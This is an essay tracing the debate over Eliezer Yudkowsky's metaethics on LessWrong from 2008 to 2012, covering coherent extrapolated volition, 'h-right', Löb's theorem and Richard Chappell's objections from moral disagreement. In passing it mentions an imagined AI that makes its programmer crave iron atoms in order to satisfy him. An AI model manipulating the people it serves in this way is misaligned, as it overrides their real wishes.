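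Another commenter pressed him on this. Yudkowsky approved of some influences on a person's morality and disapproved of others, but he wouldn't describe the approved ones as "having heard and understood all relevant arguments". He replied that he would happily put it that way if he thought he could get away with it, but that using the word "relevant" already assumes the distinction between approved and disapproved influences, and hearing arguments in different orders might lead a person to different conclusions. He also couldn't define a person's extrapolated morality as whatever that extrapolated morality says it should be, because a program written like that would either run forever or output anything at all. The extrapolation has to start from the person's current values, and any way of extrapolating them is itself open to moral challenge.

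When the commenter pointed out that he would distrust an AI that persuaded him using only true facts, Yudkowsky agreed. He said there were AIs he would trust to drug him and others he wouldn't trust to tell him the truth. His main idea for a Friendly AI was to have it search through all the orders in which a person might hear arguments and see how far the results cohered. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't define "right" for a person in cases where the results don't cohere.

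### The punchline

In *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, Yudkowsky (2008) began by worrying that his drive for a full explanation had obscured his main point, which was that there is no essence of goodness apart from things like truth, happiness and sentient life. He had in mind readers who accepted his list of good things but still wanted to know what made them good.

He thought they had mistaken the brain's label "good" for one more property of an event because it feels like one, as the remainder tags do in his July example. Yudkowsky said that all the values together account for the label, with nothing left over. People can doubt this because every simple rule has a counterexample, so no single value accounts for the label, and neither do any five. He asked how anyone could tell a perfectly empty label of "good" from a perfectly empty label of "bad".

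A reader called GBM asked how this differed from personal preference. Yudkowsky answered that a brain computes every judgment, moral or not, but that the justification for most goods doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Tyrrell McAllister wasn't sure the distinction was valid, and gave the example of persuading a friend, who prefers walnuts, to choose rocky road ice cream over almond praline. McAllister would mention the walnuts but wouldn't bother to add "and you prefer walnuts". The argument would be about the ice cream, just as a moral argument is about the child on the tracks.

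Yudkowsky proposed testing whether a preference is part of a justification by imagining that the preference changed. If the friend came to prefer almonds, it would be right to choose the praline, so the friend's preference was part of the justification all along, even if no one mentioned it. The murder pill gives the opposite result, because wanting to murder would not make murder right. The test also deals with an objection from a reader of the previous post, who doubted that people refuse to change their own desires and asked who would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Changing a person's taste in drinks does change which drinks are worth having.

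Roko, the commenter who had earlier argued for a canonical system of values, thought Yudkowsky had defined about six billion rightnesses, one for each person. He asked whose rightness would go into the AI, and suggested "rational western values". Yudkowsky called him "my dear savage barbarian child" and told him he had very little perspective on his place in history. Yudkowsky said that coherent extrapolated volition was meant to avoid being a jerk as far as possible, and that he didn't expect it to produce a morality everyone agreed with. He wrote, "My metaethics is real and objective, just not universal."

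Roko quoted a definition on which moral objectivism requires moral judgments to be true or false whatever anyone believes or feels. Yudkowsky said his view met this definition, since whether someone dragged the child off the tracks doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, and facts like that are what he meant by "good". Roko replied that Yudkowsky had only written down his own feelings and called them objective, and would have written something else if he had felt differently. Both had a point, since the child's position on the tracks is an objective fact, but Yudkowsky's values explain why his word "good" refers to that fact rather than another.

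Manon de Gaillande noticed that the post's consolation would work equally well on a paperclip maximizer. Someone could tell the maximizer that "good" means "maximizes paperclips", and that it would be a pity to give up the beauty of a universe full of paperclips over a philosophical mistake. De Gaillande didn't care about some of the things most people care about, and had hoped for an argument that would make common morality feel like more than a patch. Yudkowsky had said in July that no argument could persuade every mind, so he could hardly promise one. But he had written the post for people who already valued the things he listed, and it offered little to anyone else.

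### Bob and Sally

The philosopher Richard Chappell made the most influential objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. If Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, they plainly disagree. But if Bob's "wrong" means "prohibited by Bob's standard", Sally can accept what he said, because Bob's standard may well prohibit abortion. If she answers that her own standard permits abortion, she has changed the subject. Since moral disagreement exists, Chappell concluded, "whatever Eliezer purports to be analysing here, it is not morality".

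Nick Tarleton had raised a similar worry in July, but he didn't mind if the theory departed a little from ordinary speech. Chappell held that any adequate theory has to account for moral disagreement.

Others in the thread doubted that he was entitled to this. A reader called steven thought that a pencil-maximizing AI and a paperclip-maximizing AI need not disagree about any fact. Allan Crossman imagined two children arguing over whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better. He said we would explain their argument by their mistaken belief that there is a deep fact about it. He wondered whether moral disputes could be like that too, which would explain why people feel they disagree without showing that they do.

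Yudkowsky replied on 10 August in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He objected to Chappell's supposition that nobody disputes what Bob's standard implies about abortion, because Bob himself could be wrong about it. He guessed that Chappell was picturing the standard as a flat list of opinions that included "abortion is wrong". Yudkowsky meant something more like a compact program whose results nobody can see in advance. For example, one simple abstract computer with six internal states and two symbols prints more than 10^1439 ones before it stops, which nobody could guess from a glance at its rules.

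He listed several ways Bob could be mistaken. Bob may falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. He may have reached his view of personhood while confused about consciousness. His Christian upbringing may still bias his judgment even though he now rejects its influence. Or he may think that God decides what is right and has forbidden abortion in the Bible.

Yudkowsky said that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and could be wrong about it. He wrote a conversation in which Bob and Sally, now "unrealistically sophisticated", check whether they meet these conditions. Each thinks most humans would come to share their view if they knew the facts and had heard the arguments. Neither can fully inspect their own standard, but they expect the two standards to be similar enough to give the same answer about abortion. So they agree to treat it as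 one question until someone shows otherwise. Bob adds that if their standards turn out to differ on this point, "We would agree that we have a disagreement, but we would both be wrong."

Chappell answered that he had never meant to say people can't be mistaken about their own moral commitments. He had only stipulated that Bob wasn't mistaken in this case. He held that Bob and Sally could disagree without talking past each other even if no argument could move either of them, and he saw Yudkowsky's denial of this as a significant drawback of his theory. He thought the concept of morality essentially involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents, so Bob and Sally would be talking about the same thing whatever was in their heads.

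Yudkowsky's point about error doesn't answer this version of the objection. Chappell stipulates that the two standards really differ, so it doesn't help that Bob might have misread his own. The post's answer to that case is that the two people are mistaken in thinking they disagree and are only "directed by different algorithms". Yudkowsky denied that anyone could strip "should" of every particular criterion and still have something for a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer to disagree about. He also thought Chappell could offer moral disagreement only as an apparent fact, and couldn't treat it as beyond question before anyone had explained what it was.

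A commenter named Carl asked what Chappell meant by "fully reasonable". He said that if a superintelligent pencil maximizer with a superhuman understanding of human ethics didn't qualify, Chappell seemed to have built his own morality into the word. Chappell replied that he took reasonableness as a basic notion he couldn't analyse further, since analysis has to stop somewhere. He supposed that it entailed certain moral norms, though probably not exactly his own. He argued that reasonableness must involve more than consistency and skill at reaching one's goals, because a mind could update its beliefs perfectly and still expect the future to be unlike the past, and we would call that mind unreasonable.

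His example shows that there may be norms of reasoning beyond consistency, which Yudkowsky would probably grant, but it gives less support to the idea that there are such norms of morality. A mind that expects the sun not to rise tomorrow disagrees with us about the sun, and we can check in the morning who was right. It's much harder to say what the pencil maximizer has got wrong. Chappell's theory lets Bob and Sally disagree in every case, but it requires a kind of fact he can't explain. Yudkowsky's theory doesn't require such facts, but it makes whether Bob and Sally really disagree depend on their psychology.

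Yudkowsky was fairly confident about the psychology. He thought it extreme to say that we and another human being have nothing to argue about and are only different optimization processes, and he advised saving that claim for paperclip maximizers. In his view, even a psychopath shares our standard if, when fully informed, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that cured the condition. Yudkowsky said he would take such a pill himself if someone told him that his ability to care about others was damaged compared with other people's, because he didn't want to be alone in some unoccupied region of the space of minds. A reader replied that Yudkowsky's ability to believe in a personal creator was also damaged compared with other people's, and asked whether he wanted a pill for that too. His theory allows him to refuse, since his own values decide which differences count as damage, but it allows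 a psychopath to refuse the first pill on the same grounds.

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating how alike humans are. Larry D'Anna defended him, arguing that in a sexually reproducing species, a gene can hardly spread if it depends on other genes that most of the population lacks. He concluded that complicated mental machinery must be nearly universal, apart from differences between the sexes, and that individuals can differ only in small ways.

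Another reader described a machine that makes as many copies as it can of whatever object it is given. Two machines of the same design, one given a paperclip and the other a pencil, end up with entirely different goals. This is a good objection because D'Anna's argument is about the machinery, and people's values may depend heavily on what they learn. Yudkowsky said in the thread that he did not assert that all humans end up in the same moral frame of reference, only that people usually underestimate how alike they are.

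### "Dynamic" and "h-right"

In the same reply to Chappell, Yudkowsky conceded that "computation" was not the "Word of Power" he had thought it was. He suggested that readers substitute "idealized abstract dynamic", and two days later he published *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*. He wanted to correct the idea that a computation is either a list of outputs or whatever a particular piece of hardware happens to do.

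A pocket calculator illustrates the new words. If a loose wire makes it display 6 for 2 + 3, we say it has malfunctioned, because we judge it by the arithmetic it was built to carry out. That arithmetic is abstract, since many different machines could perform it, and idealized, since none of them performs it perfectly. "Dynamic" suggests something that unfolds step by step. Similarly, Bob's morality would be what his moral thinking carries out imperfectly, and Bob could get it wrong. The comparison is weakest on who decides what counts as a malfunction, because a person, unlike a calculator, has no designer or manual to consult, only the moral thinking under examination.

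Yudkowsky's parable of the pebblesorters, published on 10 August, gave him a second standard to compare with the human one. He wrote it to counter the hope that any intelligent mind would discover morality unaided, but it also encouraged readers to conclude that the two standards had equal standing and that preferring the human one was arbitrary.

He took up that charge in *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?*. Human concern for sentient life is arbitrary by the pebblesorters' standard, because it has nothing to do with the size of heaps, and concern with heaps is likewise arbitrary by the human standard. Yudkowsky denied that there was a neutral kind of arbitrariness by which someone on neither side could judge both.

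Something is "h-right" if it meets the human standard and "p-right" if it meets the pebblesorters' standard. A heap of 103 pebbles is p-right, and saving a child is h-right. A pebblesorter who knew enough about people could agree that saving a child is h-right but feel no inclination to do it.

Yudkowsky was willing to use the "h" prefix to compare species, but in ordinary speech he said "right". The prefix identifies the standard, much as the number in Sexiness_20934 does. It doesn't make humanity part of that standard, which contains no rule to "do whatever humans want".

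Tom McCabe posted a thought experiment under *Morality as Fixed Computation* that shows why this matters. Suppose the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" reprogram everyone to enjoy murdering and being murdered. The question is whether an AI should then help people murder each other or go by what they wanted before. If "right" meant "whatever humans want", murder would have become right. Humanity would be a Type 2 calculator, and anyone who could rewrite human wants could rewrite morality. If "right" refers to the present human standard, murder would still be wrong, even though nobody would care anymore.

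D'Anna wanted the AI to change everyone back and would not take moral arguments from murder-lovers seriously. McCabe warned him that a time traveller from 1800 could dismiss the case against slavery in the same way. D'Anna accepted this as a general caution but not about murder, saying that if he knew anything about morality, he knew murder was wrong. Yudkowsky's theory can distinguish the two cases in principle, because some arguments against slavery would have moved the man from 1800 by standards he already had, whereas the Dark Lords used no arguments. In practice, though, the man from 1800 would have felt as sure as D'Anna did.

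### The lesson from Löb's theorem

In *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, posted on 19 August, Yudkowsky considered why his explanations weren't getting through. He had thought the groundwork for explaining his metaethics was in place, but he was no longer sure he was even close. He had described morality as a "computation", then explained that by "computation" he meant "abstracted idealized dynamic", and neither had worked. He still couldn't get across the difference between "do the right thing", "do the human thing" and "do my own thing".

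Yudkowsky blamed the failure on an unexpectedly large *inferential distance*, his name for the number of steps between what a reader already accepts and what a writer is trying to explain. He suspected the missing steps came from mathematical logic, where he had learned to distinguish using a set of rules from declaring them trustworthy. He had needed to practise the mathematics before the distinction stuck.

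His example was Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A machine running PA accepts a statement when it finds a proof of it from the axioms. PA doesn't include the general claim that whatever PA proves is true, although mathematicians have never caught it proving anything false. Someone who trusts PA can add that claim as a set of new axioms, one for each statement T:

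If PA proves T, then T.

Yudkowsky called the enlarged system PA+1. It can prove some true statements about numbers that PA can't, and it is as safe as PA seems to be, since its new axioms state only that PA is sound, not that PA+1 is.

It might seem harmless to go a little further and let a system vouch for itself. Self-PA has all the axioms of PA and also, for each statement T:

If Self-PA proves T, then T.

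By Löb's theorem, if a system of this kind can prove "if this system proves T, then T", it can also prove T. Self-PA has that conditional as an axiom for every T, including "1 = 2", so it proves every statement, true or false.

One reader wondered how anyone could write axioms that refer to the system they belong to. Another supplied a related construction, using one of Kurt Gödel's methods to build a sentence equivalent to "PA together with this sentence is consistent". Adding that sentence to PA gives a system that proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem any such system is inconsistent.

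Yudkowsky compared these systems to his calculators. PA is like the Type 1 calculator, which adds 2 and 3. PA+1 is like a third calculator, which computes what the Type 1 calculator will display, perhaps by tracing its transistors, and so also gets 5. Self-PA is like the Type 2 calculator.

In the moral case, someone who pulls a child off the tracks because the child would otherwise die is using a moral framework, as PA uses its axioms, and need not have any opinion about the framework. A psychologist who studied human moral reasoning and declared it sound would be endorsing it from outside, as PA+1 endorses PA. Someone who thought that any conclusion they reached was right because they had reached it would be like Self-PA. Yudkowsky meant "right" to name the framework that moves the rescuer. He didn't mean it as a general license to do whatever one prefers, or as a term like "utility function"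 that fits the values of any species.

The comparison is loose because Self-PA fails by proving everything, while the Type 2 calculator gives a single answer and fails only because any other answer would have been just as good. Yudkowsky allowed that Löb's theorem might not apply directly. People aren't formal systems, and they inevitably ask why they should trust whatever framework they use. He admitted that he used induction to conclude that induction works, and that he had been unable to show anything inconsistent in this.

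The next post, *No License To Be Human*, applied the lesson to h-right. Being human explains why a person has the human standard, but it doesn't justify anything the standard recommends. A reader later asked Yudkowsky whether anything besides the preferences of a man called Gary could justify saying what Gary should do, and suggested that nothing could. Yudkowsky cited this post and called the question ill-formed. He replied that when Gary wonders what is right, Gary is wondering something like what would help people have more fun, not what would match the preferences in Gary's brain. As evidence, he said Gary would refuse a pill to change his preferences, because the pill wouldn't change what is right.

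### Readers who kept the levels apart

A reader called IL disputed the diagnosis in the post's comments, saying of their own objection to the theory, "I don't think it's because I mixed levels." IL accepted that a person's values determine which moral arguments count, and that the arguments then change the values. But IL doubted, as Marcello had under *The Meaning of Right*, that this process would always lead one person to the same result. Another commenter, who was trying to explain the theory to IL, thought that if it didn't, this would disprove Yudkowsky's metaethics and end any hope for a useful notion of morality.

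Jadagul stated the condition more exactly. There is a single destination only if a person who learns two sets of facts, revising their morality after each, ends up with the same morality whichever set comes first. Jadagul saw no reason to expect that always to happen. Another reader, Vladimir, thought any difference caused by the order would be an error to correct, like a change of values caused by a pill. That would work only if the person's current values determined which order was mistaken. A commenter named Patrick suspected that they sometimes don't, and that two different moralities might both be right extensions of the person's current one.

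Yudkowsky replied that he had never said that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome, and warned readers not to assume he held an idea just because his critics attacked him for it. "Coherent" in the name of his proposal meant that an AI should act only on the parts of an extrapolation that cohere, and keep options open elsewhere. Jadagul found that this explained a lot and now mostly agreed with him. The misunderstanding Yudkowsky had suspected was real, but it was about convergence, not Löb's theorem.

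Another commenter praised the posts on Löb's theorem but said they had added no credibility to claims like "I favor the human one because it is h-right", and advised Yudkowsky to state human values as a preference and be an "out-of-the-closet-relativist". This advice doesn't depend on confusing PA with Self-PA, since someone who keeps all the levels distinct can still ask why we should reason from these moral axioms and not others, or whether Bob and Sally are reasoning from the same ones. The analogy explains why a pill doesn't change what is right, but it doesn't address two people with different frameworks, which was what had troubled Tarleton and Chappell.

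Yudkowsky tried again in 2012 with the sequence *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners*, but he still thought his opponents had missed the point. In a later exchange on LessWrong, he wrote that the opposing position looked to him like an "outright failure to understand what is being said" rather than disagreement. The reader he was arguing with thought Yudkowsky was the one misunderstanding. This reader was sure they understood the error that *No License To Be Human* warns against, and knew that changing humans wouldn't change what Yudkowsky meant by "right". The reader wrote, "If I'm making a mistake, it's not that one."

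## Luke Muehlhauser's question and Richard Chappell's answer, 2011

By early 2011, more than two years after the posts on Löb's theorem, Luke Muehlhauser still couldn't say what Yudkowsky's theory was, though he knew academic metaethics well and called the field his specialty. Muehlhauser, who became executive director of the Singularity Institute later that year, asked LessWrong for help as lukeprog in *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?* (2011), which drew 375 comments.

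Muehlhauser had read the whole sequence twice, and large parts of it made no sense to him. He estimated it at about 300 dense pages and said he couldn't keep it all in his head at once. He took some comfort that Robin Hanson and Toby Ord, whom he called professionals, hadn't understood it either, even after several rounds of discussion with Yudkowsky. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, had told him the theory resembled Michael Smith's, but Muehlhauser couldn't see the resemblance. Smith explains what we have reason to do by what we would want if we were fully rational.

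Muehlhauser blamed Yudkowsky's vocabulary. Yudkowsky had got little out of academic philosophy, so he wrote about morality in his own terms, which a reader might need hundreds of posts to learn. Muehlhauser wished he would just state his positions on the standard questions: whether moral claims are true or false, whether judging an act right necessarily moves a person to do it, what can justify saying that someone should do something, and how we come to know it.

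Muehlhauser's own views may also have made Yudkowsky's theory harder for him to understand. He held that only preferences can justify a "should", and he kept looking for where they did this in the theory.

### Chappell's summary

The comment that helped Muehlhauser came from Richard Chappell, who had objected in 2008 that Yudkowsky's theory couldn't account for moral disagreement. It became the highest-scoring comment in the thread, with 63 points. Chappell restated the theory using a distinction from the philosophy of language between what a word refers to and what makes it refer to that thing.

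In Putnam's example, "water" refers to H2O because H2O is the clear liquid in the rivers around us, but that fact about our rivers isn't part of what the word means.

Chappell thought Yudkowsky treated "right" in the same way. The word means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these letters stand for things outside the speaker's head, such as people staying alive and being happy. It has that meaning because the speaker values X, Y and Z, or would do so after some suitable idealization, which Chappell called somewhat mysterious. We can combine the two claims into one formula:

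Right(act) = the act promotes G, where G is the list of things that the actual speaker, suitably idealized, values

The speaker's values settle what goes on the list. Once the list is complete, the speaker plays no further part, and we can judge any act in any imagined world by whether it promotes the things listed. In Chappell's view, readers went wrong by moving the speaker's values into the meaning of the word:

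Right(act) = the act promotes whatever the speaker happens to value

This second formula is simple subjectivism. Under it, whether an act is right depends on the speaker's current values, so changing those values changes what is right.

Chappell tested the difference by imagining KillerRichard, a version of himself who has a serial killer's values instead of valuing people's lives. When the actual Richard asks whether murder would be right in KillerRichard's world, his word "right" refers to his own list, so the answer is no. Under the subjectivist formula, the answer would be yes, because it would depend on the killer's values. But when KillerRichard shouts "Murder is right!", his word refers to a different list, and what he says is true. The two speak slightly different languages, and each can accept what the other says once he has translated it. Chappell concluded that they are talking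 past each other and don't really disagree.

*The Meaning of Right* left open what a man who had taken the murder pill would mean by calling killing "right". Chappell's summary gives a definite answer, the same one that the case of Fred and Bloogah suggested.

Muehlhauser was delighted. He wrote that Chappell was speaking his language, hoped Chappell had described Yudkowsky's view correctly, and added a note to his post saying that the comment had made sense of the theory for him. He also suspected a trick, because calling "right" a rigid designator might make Yudkowsky's claims sound absolute without justification, even if Yudkowsky didn't intend this.

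### What Chappell liked about the theory

Chappell saw advantages in the view he had described, though he didn't hold it. It doesn't imply that we could do right by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy and then satisfying them, as Yudkowsky's imaginary AI did when it made its programmer crave iron atoms. It also fits ordinary moral talk better than simple subjectivism does, because it treats moral claims as being about lives and happiness rather than about the speaker. Chappell saw a similarity here to the philosopher Mark Schroeder's view that our reasons come from our desires but consist in the things we desire.

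Finally, the theory needs nothing beyond the natural world, which should appeal to anyone who finds other kinds of moral fact spooky. But Chappell would rather such people accepted J. L. Mackie's error theory, because he didn't think Yudkowsky's theory fitted moral talk well enough. Error theorists agree that ordinary moral claims are about standards independent of us, but think the claims are false because no such standards exist.

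### The objection from disagreement

Chappell assumed that people can disagree about morality at the most basic level. Two people may share the concept of a reason and still disagree about which features of an act give us reasons to do it. On Chappell's reading of Yudkowsky's theory, these two would be like Richard and KillerRichard.

Matt Simpson, a commenter who explained the theory several times in the thread, answered that people don't fully know their own values, so they may appear to disagree fundamentally when they don't. Wei Dai, another regular, thought Chappell had left out the most important part, the computation. For Yudkowsky, "right" refers to a process of sorting out our intuitions, not to the list of goods the process yields, so two people who share that process can disagree about what it will yield.

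Chappell granted that the computation allowed for more mistakes, but he didn't think it changed the structure of the theory. He thought two people with different computations could know everything that followed from their own and still sincerely disagree about which of the two, if either, was tracking the real reasons. Vladimir Nesov asked how a disagreement that nothing could resolve, even in principle, differs from talking past each other.

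Chappell gave his clearest answer that July, in an exchange with a commenter called lessdazed. He argued that Yudkowsky's theory makes moral words behave like "I". If one man says "I am tall" and another replies "No, I am not tall!", the reply is absurd, because each is talking about himself. But if a woman says "I ought to have an abortion", someone can sensibly reply "No, you ought not", even if both are logically omniscient.

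Lessdazed thought this begged the question. Chappell needed people who know every consequence of their own standards, not just the intelligent people we can easily picture disagreeing about abortion, and he hadn't shown that such people would still be arguing about one thing. This criticism is fair if the example is meant to prove that there is a common subject. The example is better as evidence of how people use the word, which Chappell said was all he wanted. He was arguing only that Yudkowsky's account of moral words isn't what people mean by them, not that moral facts exist.

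Lessdazed replied with a childhood discovery that the tooth fairy had really been Mother all along. Chappell said lessdazed had instead discovered that the tooth fairy doesn't exist and that somebody else had been leaving the coins. He liked the comparison, though, and thought that saying morality exists "as a computation" was a lot like saying the tooth fairy exists as one's mother. Lessdazed pointed out that people often keep using a word after it loses something that once seemed essential to it, as with "writing", which now includes pressing keys.

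Chappell and lessdazed disagreed about whether independence from human attitudes is essential to morality, as magic is to the tooth fairy, or inessential, as the pen is to writing. Chappell thought most people treat it as essential, and lessdazed answered that many people already use "moral" without that commitment. Both were relying only on their personal experience of how people use the word.

### Can our deepest values be wrong?

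Chappell next objected that the theory gives people a kind of infallibility. If my deepest values determine what I mean by "right", then I can know that those values are right without examining them. Chappell found this implausible, even if people are infallible only about their fundamental values.

A commenter called komponisto, who thought the summary excellent, answered that introspection is unreliable and we can be mistaken about our own values. Another, Kutta, agreed and added that there must be a huge number of moral arguments that would change Kutta's current values. This reply does allow for moral error in the ordinary sense. For example, a man who thinks he values honor above everything may discover that he was only afraid of being laughed at, and that some of his moral beliefs were therefore false.

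But Chappell hadn't denied that. He objected that the theory would let me be sure that my fundamental values are right, whatever they turn out to be. Kutta accepted this implication, since it meant only knowing that one is running some computation. Chappell replied that we don't know that our fundamental values are right, although we do know that we are running some computation. If the theory treats these as the same piece of knowledge, he argued, it misdescribes the concept of rightness. He called this a variation on Moore's open question argument.

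A commenter called cousin_it was not persuaded, and argued that a powerful AI that correctly followed cousin_it's values would be good enough, whether or not those values were right by some further criterion. Anyone who agreed, cousin_it said, should find the theory adequate for its stated purpose of building a Friendly AI. That may be so, but Yudkowsky had also promised to explain what people mean by "right", and a person can be satisfied with an AI's goal without thinking that "right" means that goal.

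Wei Dai said that he could and did question whether coherent extrapolated volition was on the right track, and that Yudkowsky would have to retreat quite a bit to allow for this. But he also doubted that Chappell's objective morality existed. He agreed that it seems true that pain is bad, but said this doesn't settle which natural phenomena count as pain, how to weigh one person's pain against the annoyance of many, or how to treat identical copies of a person. He saw no way to answer such questions without relying on intuitions that vary between people. He thought arithmetic was in a much better position, since almost everyone accepts the same axioms for the whole numbers. Chappell advised anyone who doubted that objective morality exists to become an error theorist.

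### Should preferences come into it at all?

Chappell's last and most general objection was that an adequately objective theory wouldn't let preferences determine what "right" means, even in the background. He thought it wrong to say that "right" means "whatever I prefer", and hardly better to say that my preferences are why it means "promotes X, Y and Z".

Komponisto answered that nobody could have such a theory, because information about morality is found only in the minds of complex agents such as humans, and many possible minds, like the pebblesorters', don't contain it. Chappell replied that this was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to error theory. If people use moral words to talk about something that doesn't exist, they are mistaken, and finding them something else to talk about doesn't correct the mistake. Muehlhauser agreed with Chappell on this point.

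Another commenter, orthonormal, thought the objection assumed what it needed to prove. We would like morality to bind every reasonable being and naturally assume that it does, but orthonormal argued that morality isn't necessarily dead if nothing has this property. Standards common to every sane human would be enough for moral argument to work among humans. Orthonormal asked why baby-eating aliens, like those in a story by Yudkowsky, should have a veto over our moral intuitions.

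Chappell denied that he was giving the aliens a veto. He thought they were unreasonable to want to eat babies, but he didn't expect them to change their minds, and he granted that some intelligent agents might have no moral concepts. He claimed that an alien could share our concept of a reason and still be wrong about what the reasons are. Cousin_it asked what the word "unreasonable" added, and imagined an agent that wants to write the first 1000 Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in mile-high digits, leaving out the 137th. Cousin_it argued that this agent would ignore anyone who called the omission arbitrary, because the criticism wouldn't help it get what it wants. Chappell answered that he meant "unreasonable" in its ordinary, indefinable sense, as a criticism like "crazy" or "foolish", and that he couldn't help anyone who lacked the concept.

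Komponisto also responded to Yudkowsky's diagnosis of August 2008, arguing that sophisticated readers could surely tell one logical level from another. Komponisto could, and had still found the theory too relativist to satisfy people who worry about relativism, for the reasons Chappell had now spelled out about infallibility and the role of preferences.

### Yudkowsky's own answers

When Muehlhauser asked for his positions on the standard metaethical questions, Yudkowsky replied that the closest match he had found in academic philosophy was a view called "moral functionalism" or "analytical descriptivism". Philosophers associate it with Frank Jackson, who held that moral words refer to whatever ordinary properties best fit the role those words would play in our moral thinking once it had matured.

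Yudkowsky endorsed cognitivism in his answer, saying that moral claims are true or false. He added that people who use words like "should" aren't all talking about the same facts, which creates an illusion of disagreement. This is very close to the point Chappell had used KillerRichard to illustrate, and Yudkowsky didn't limit it to aliens.

On motivation, he said that people are built so that certain logical and physical facts move them to act, and that they are referring to these facts when they talk about morality. He returned to the example of three people with a pie. We find it compelling that a third each is an equal division, and we call this kind of fact "fairness". The fact that moves us is about the pie, though a fact about our brains explains why it moves us.

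Muehlhauser then asked his question about Gary, and Yudkowsky replied that Gary's preferences don't justify what Gary should do. If Gary asked what does justify it, Yudkowsky thought he could be doing one of two things. Gary may be using his sense of "should" to judge itself, in which case he will probably find that it's better to care about fairness than about his own desires. Or he may be imagining that rightness is a separate ingredient, which someone could remove from happiness and attach to pain.

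As proof, Yudkowsky said that Gary would refuse a pill to change his preferences. The commenter wedrifid pointed out that Gary would refuse it even if he were asking what would satisfy his current preferences, because a pill that gave him new ones would make that outcome less likely. Someone suggested asking Gary instead whether he wishes his parents had given him the pill as a child. Wedrifid thought the same answer applied, because Gary's present preferences are about how the world goes, whatever happens to Gary. Gary's refusal therefore rules out the idea that he just wants his preferences, whatever they are, to be satisfied. It can't show whether his question is about fairness and fun or about a fixed copy of his current preferences, which includes fairness and fun.

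Muehlhauser reported that he still hadn't had his "Aha!" moment, and listed five things he thought he understood. Yudkowsky agreed with four, among them that human values are complex and that a change of metaethics needn't change a person's daily behavior. He questioned the fifth, that nothing is fundamentally moral. He asked what it would be like if something were, and said that if Muehlhauser couldn't answer, that meant the phrase was confused, not that the claim was true. He also suspected that Muehlhauser wanted a theory in which objects become charged with value when somebody values them. Yudkowsky didn't think it mattered morally whether a paperclip maximizer likes paperclips.

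Muehlhauser then asked whether life and consciousness have value in themselves. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether a heap of five pebbles is intrinsically prime, or whether something outside the heap attaches the tag "PRIME" to it and could just as well attach it to a heap of six. The heap contains no particles of primeness, but nobody can make it composite without changing the number of pebbles. He thought the awfulness of a murder was exactly as intrinsic to the murder as primeness is to the heap. Both facts remain definite even though Pebblesorters don't care about murder and we don't care about prime heaps.

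This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that wanting murder could make it right, but it helps less with Chappell's problem. People who say "prime" share a definition and can settle disputes by dividing, whereas Chappell was asking about people who say "right" and might share no such standard.

### Did Yudkowsky endorse the summary?

In 2011, a commenter called utilitymonster, who had always read the theory as Chappell did, asked Yudkowsky directly whether this was his view but got no reply.

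Yudkowsky did endorse another comment in Muehlhauser's thread, by a reader called ata, replying "I endorse the above." Muehlhauser had suggested that moral facts are part of the natural world, that values must come from preferences, and that a person should do whatever would best fulfil that person's preferences. Ata accepted the first claim in a sense, because moral facts are facts about what a certain computation yields and belong to the natural world as much as mathematical facts do. Ata rejected the other two, arguing that caring about people's preferences is an important part of morality but not the whole of it or its source. We can learn about morality only by studying human minds and things connected with them, ata wrote, but morality isn't defined by being in human minds. If "should" meant whatever satisfies an agent's values, morality would be like the calculator that is correct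 whatever it displays.

Ata was denying that preferences make acts right, as Chappell's summary also does. This only appears to contradict Chappell's statement that "right" means what it does because of the speaker's desires. Ata says little about why the word "right" refers to this computation rather than another, which is the question Chappell answered with his second claim.

Yudkowsky came closer to Chappell late in 2012. He wrote in a post that several philosophers had compared his view to rigid designation, but that he didn't see it that way. He argued that someone who thinks of geometry on hearing the sound "numbers" is connecting the sound with a different thing, not saying anything false. Commenters told him that he had misunderstood "rigid designation". "George Washington" is rigid because we use it for the same man in every situation we imagine, whether or not other people use the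 name for somebody else.

Chappell then restated his reading and asked whether it captured Yudkowsky's view. On this reading, our desires explain how our moral concepts came to pick out love, friendship and the rest, but morality is about these things, not about our desires. Yudkowsky replied that it all sounded good to him, but asked whether Chappell could say it without the word "reference". He was uneasy about describing how moral concepts "came to pick out" certain properties, which sounded to him like describing how the idea of a next number came to pick out the whole numbers. He preferred to talk about how moral concepts came to have the power to move us.

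Yudkowsky endorsed Chappell's account of what moral claims are about, with one important reservation. He wanted to use desires to explain why we care about that subject, whereas Chappell used them to explain why moral words refer to it. If Yudkowsky is right, much of Chappell's complaint about the background role of preferences no longer applies. But KillerRichard uses the same word as Richard and means something else by it, and some fact about the two men must explain the difference.

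### Other short versions

In a rival summary that scored 13 points, Simpson wrote that you should maximize your own preferences, whatever they are. He marked each "should" with the person whose standard it used, so you should-by-your-standard maximize your preferences and should-by-my-standard maximize mine. He added that people are very uncertain about their own values, and that Yudkowsky thinks human preferences are similar enough for us to speak of a single human "should".

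Wedrifid corrected Simpson's wording, saying that Yudkowsky reserves "should" for the human standard and speaks of what other agents "would want", rather than giving each agent its own "should". Asked what a paperclip maximizer should do in a decision puzzle, Yudkowsky would happily answer that it should rewrite itself as a Friendly AI. Simpson agreed, and said he avoided Yudkowsky's terminology because he found it confusing. When another reader asked whether his summary was just ethical egoism, Simpson replied that preferences needn't be selfish, and that for Yudkowsky "should" refers to the human standard no matter who is asking.

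The correction changes the verdict on a murderer who truly values murder. Under Simpson's version, he should murder by his own standard, whereas Yudkowsky would say that he would want to murder but shouldn't. Simpson's version also makes preferences the foundation of ethics, a view Yudkowsky had just rejected in the case of Gary.

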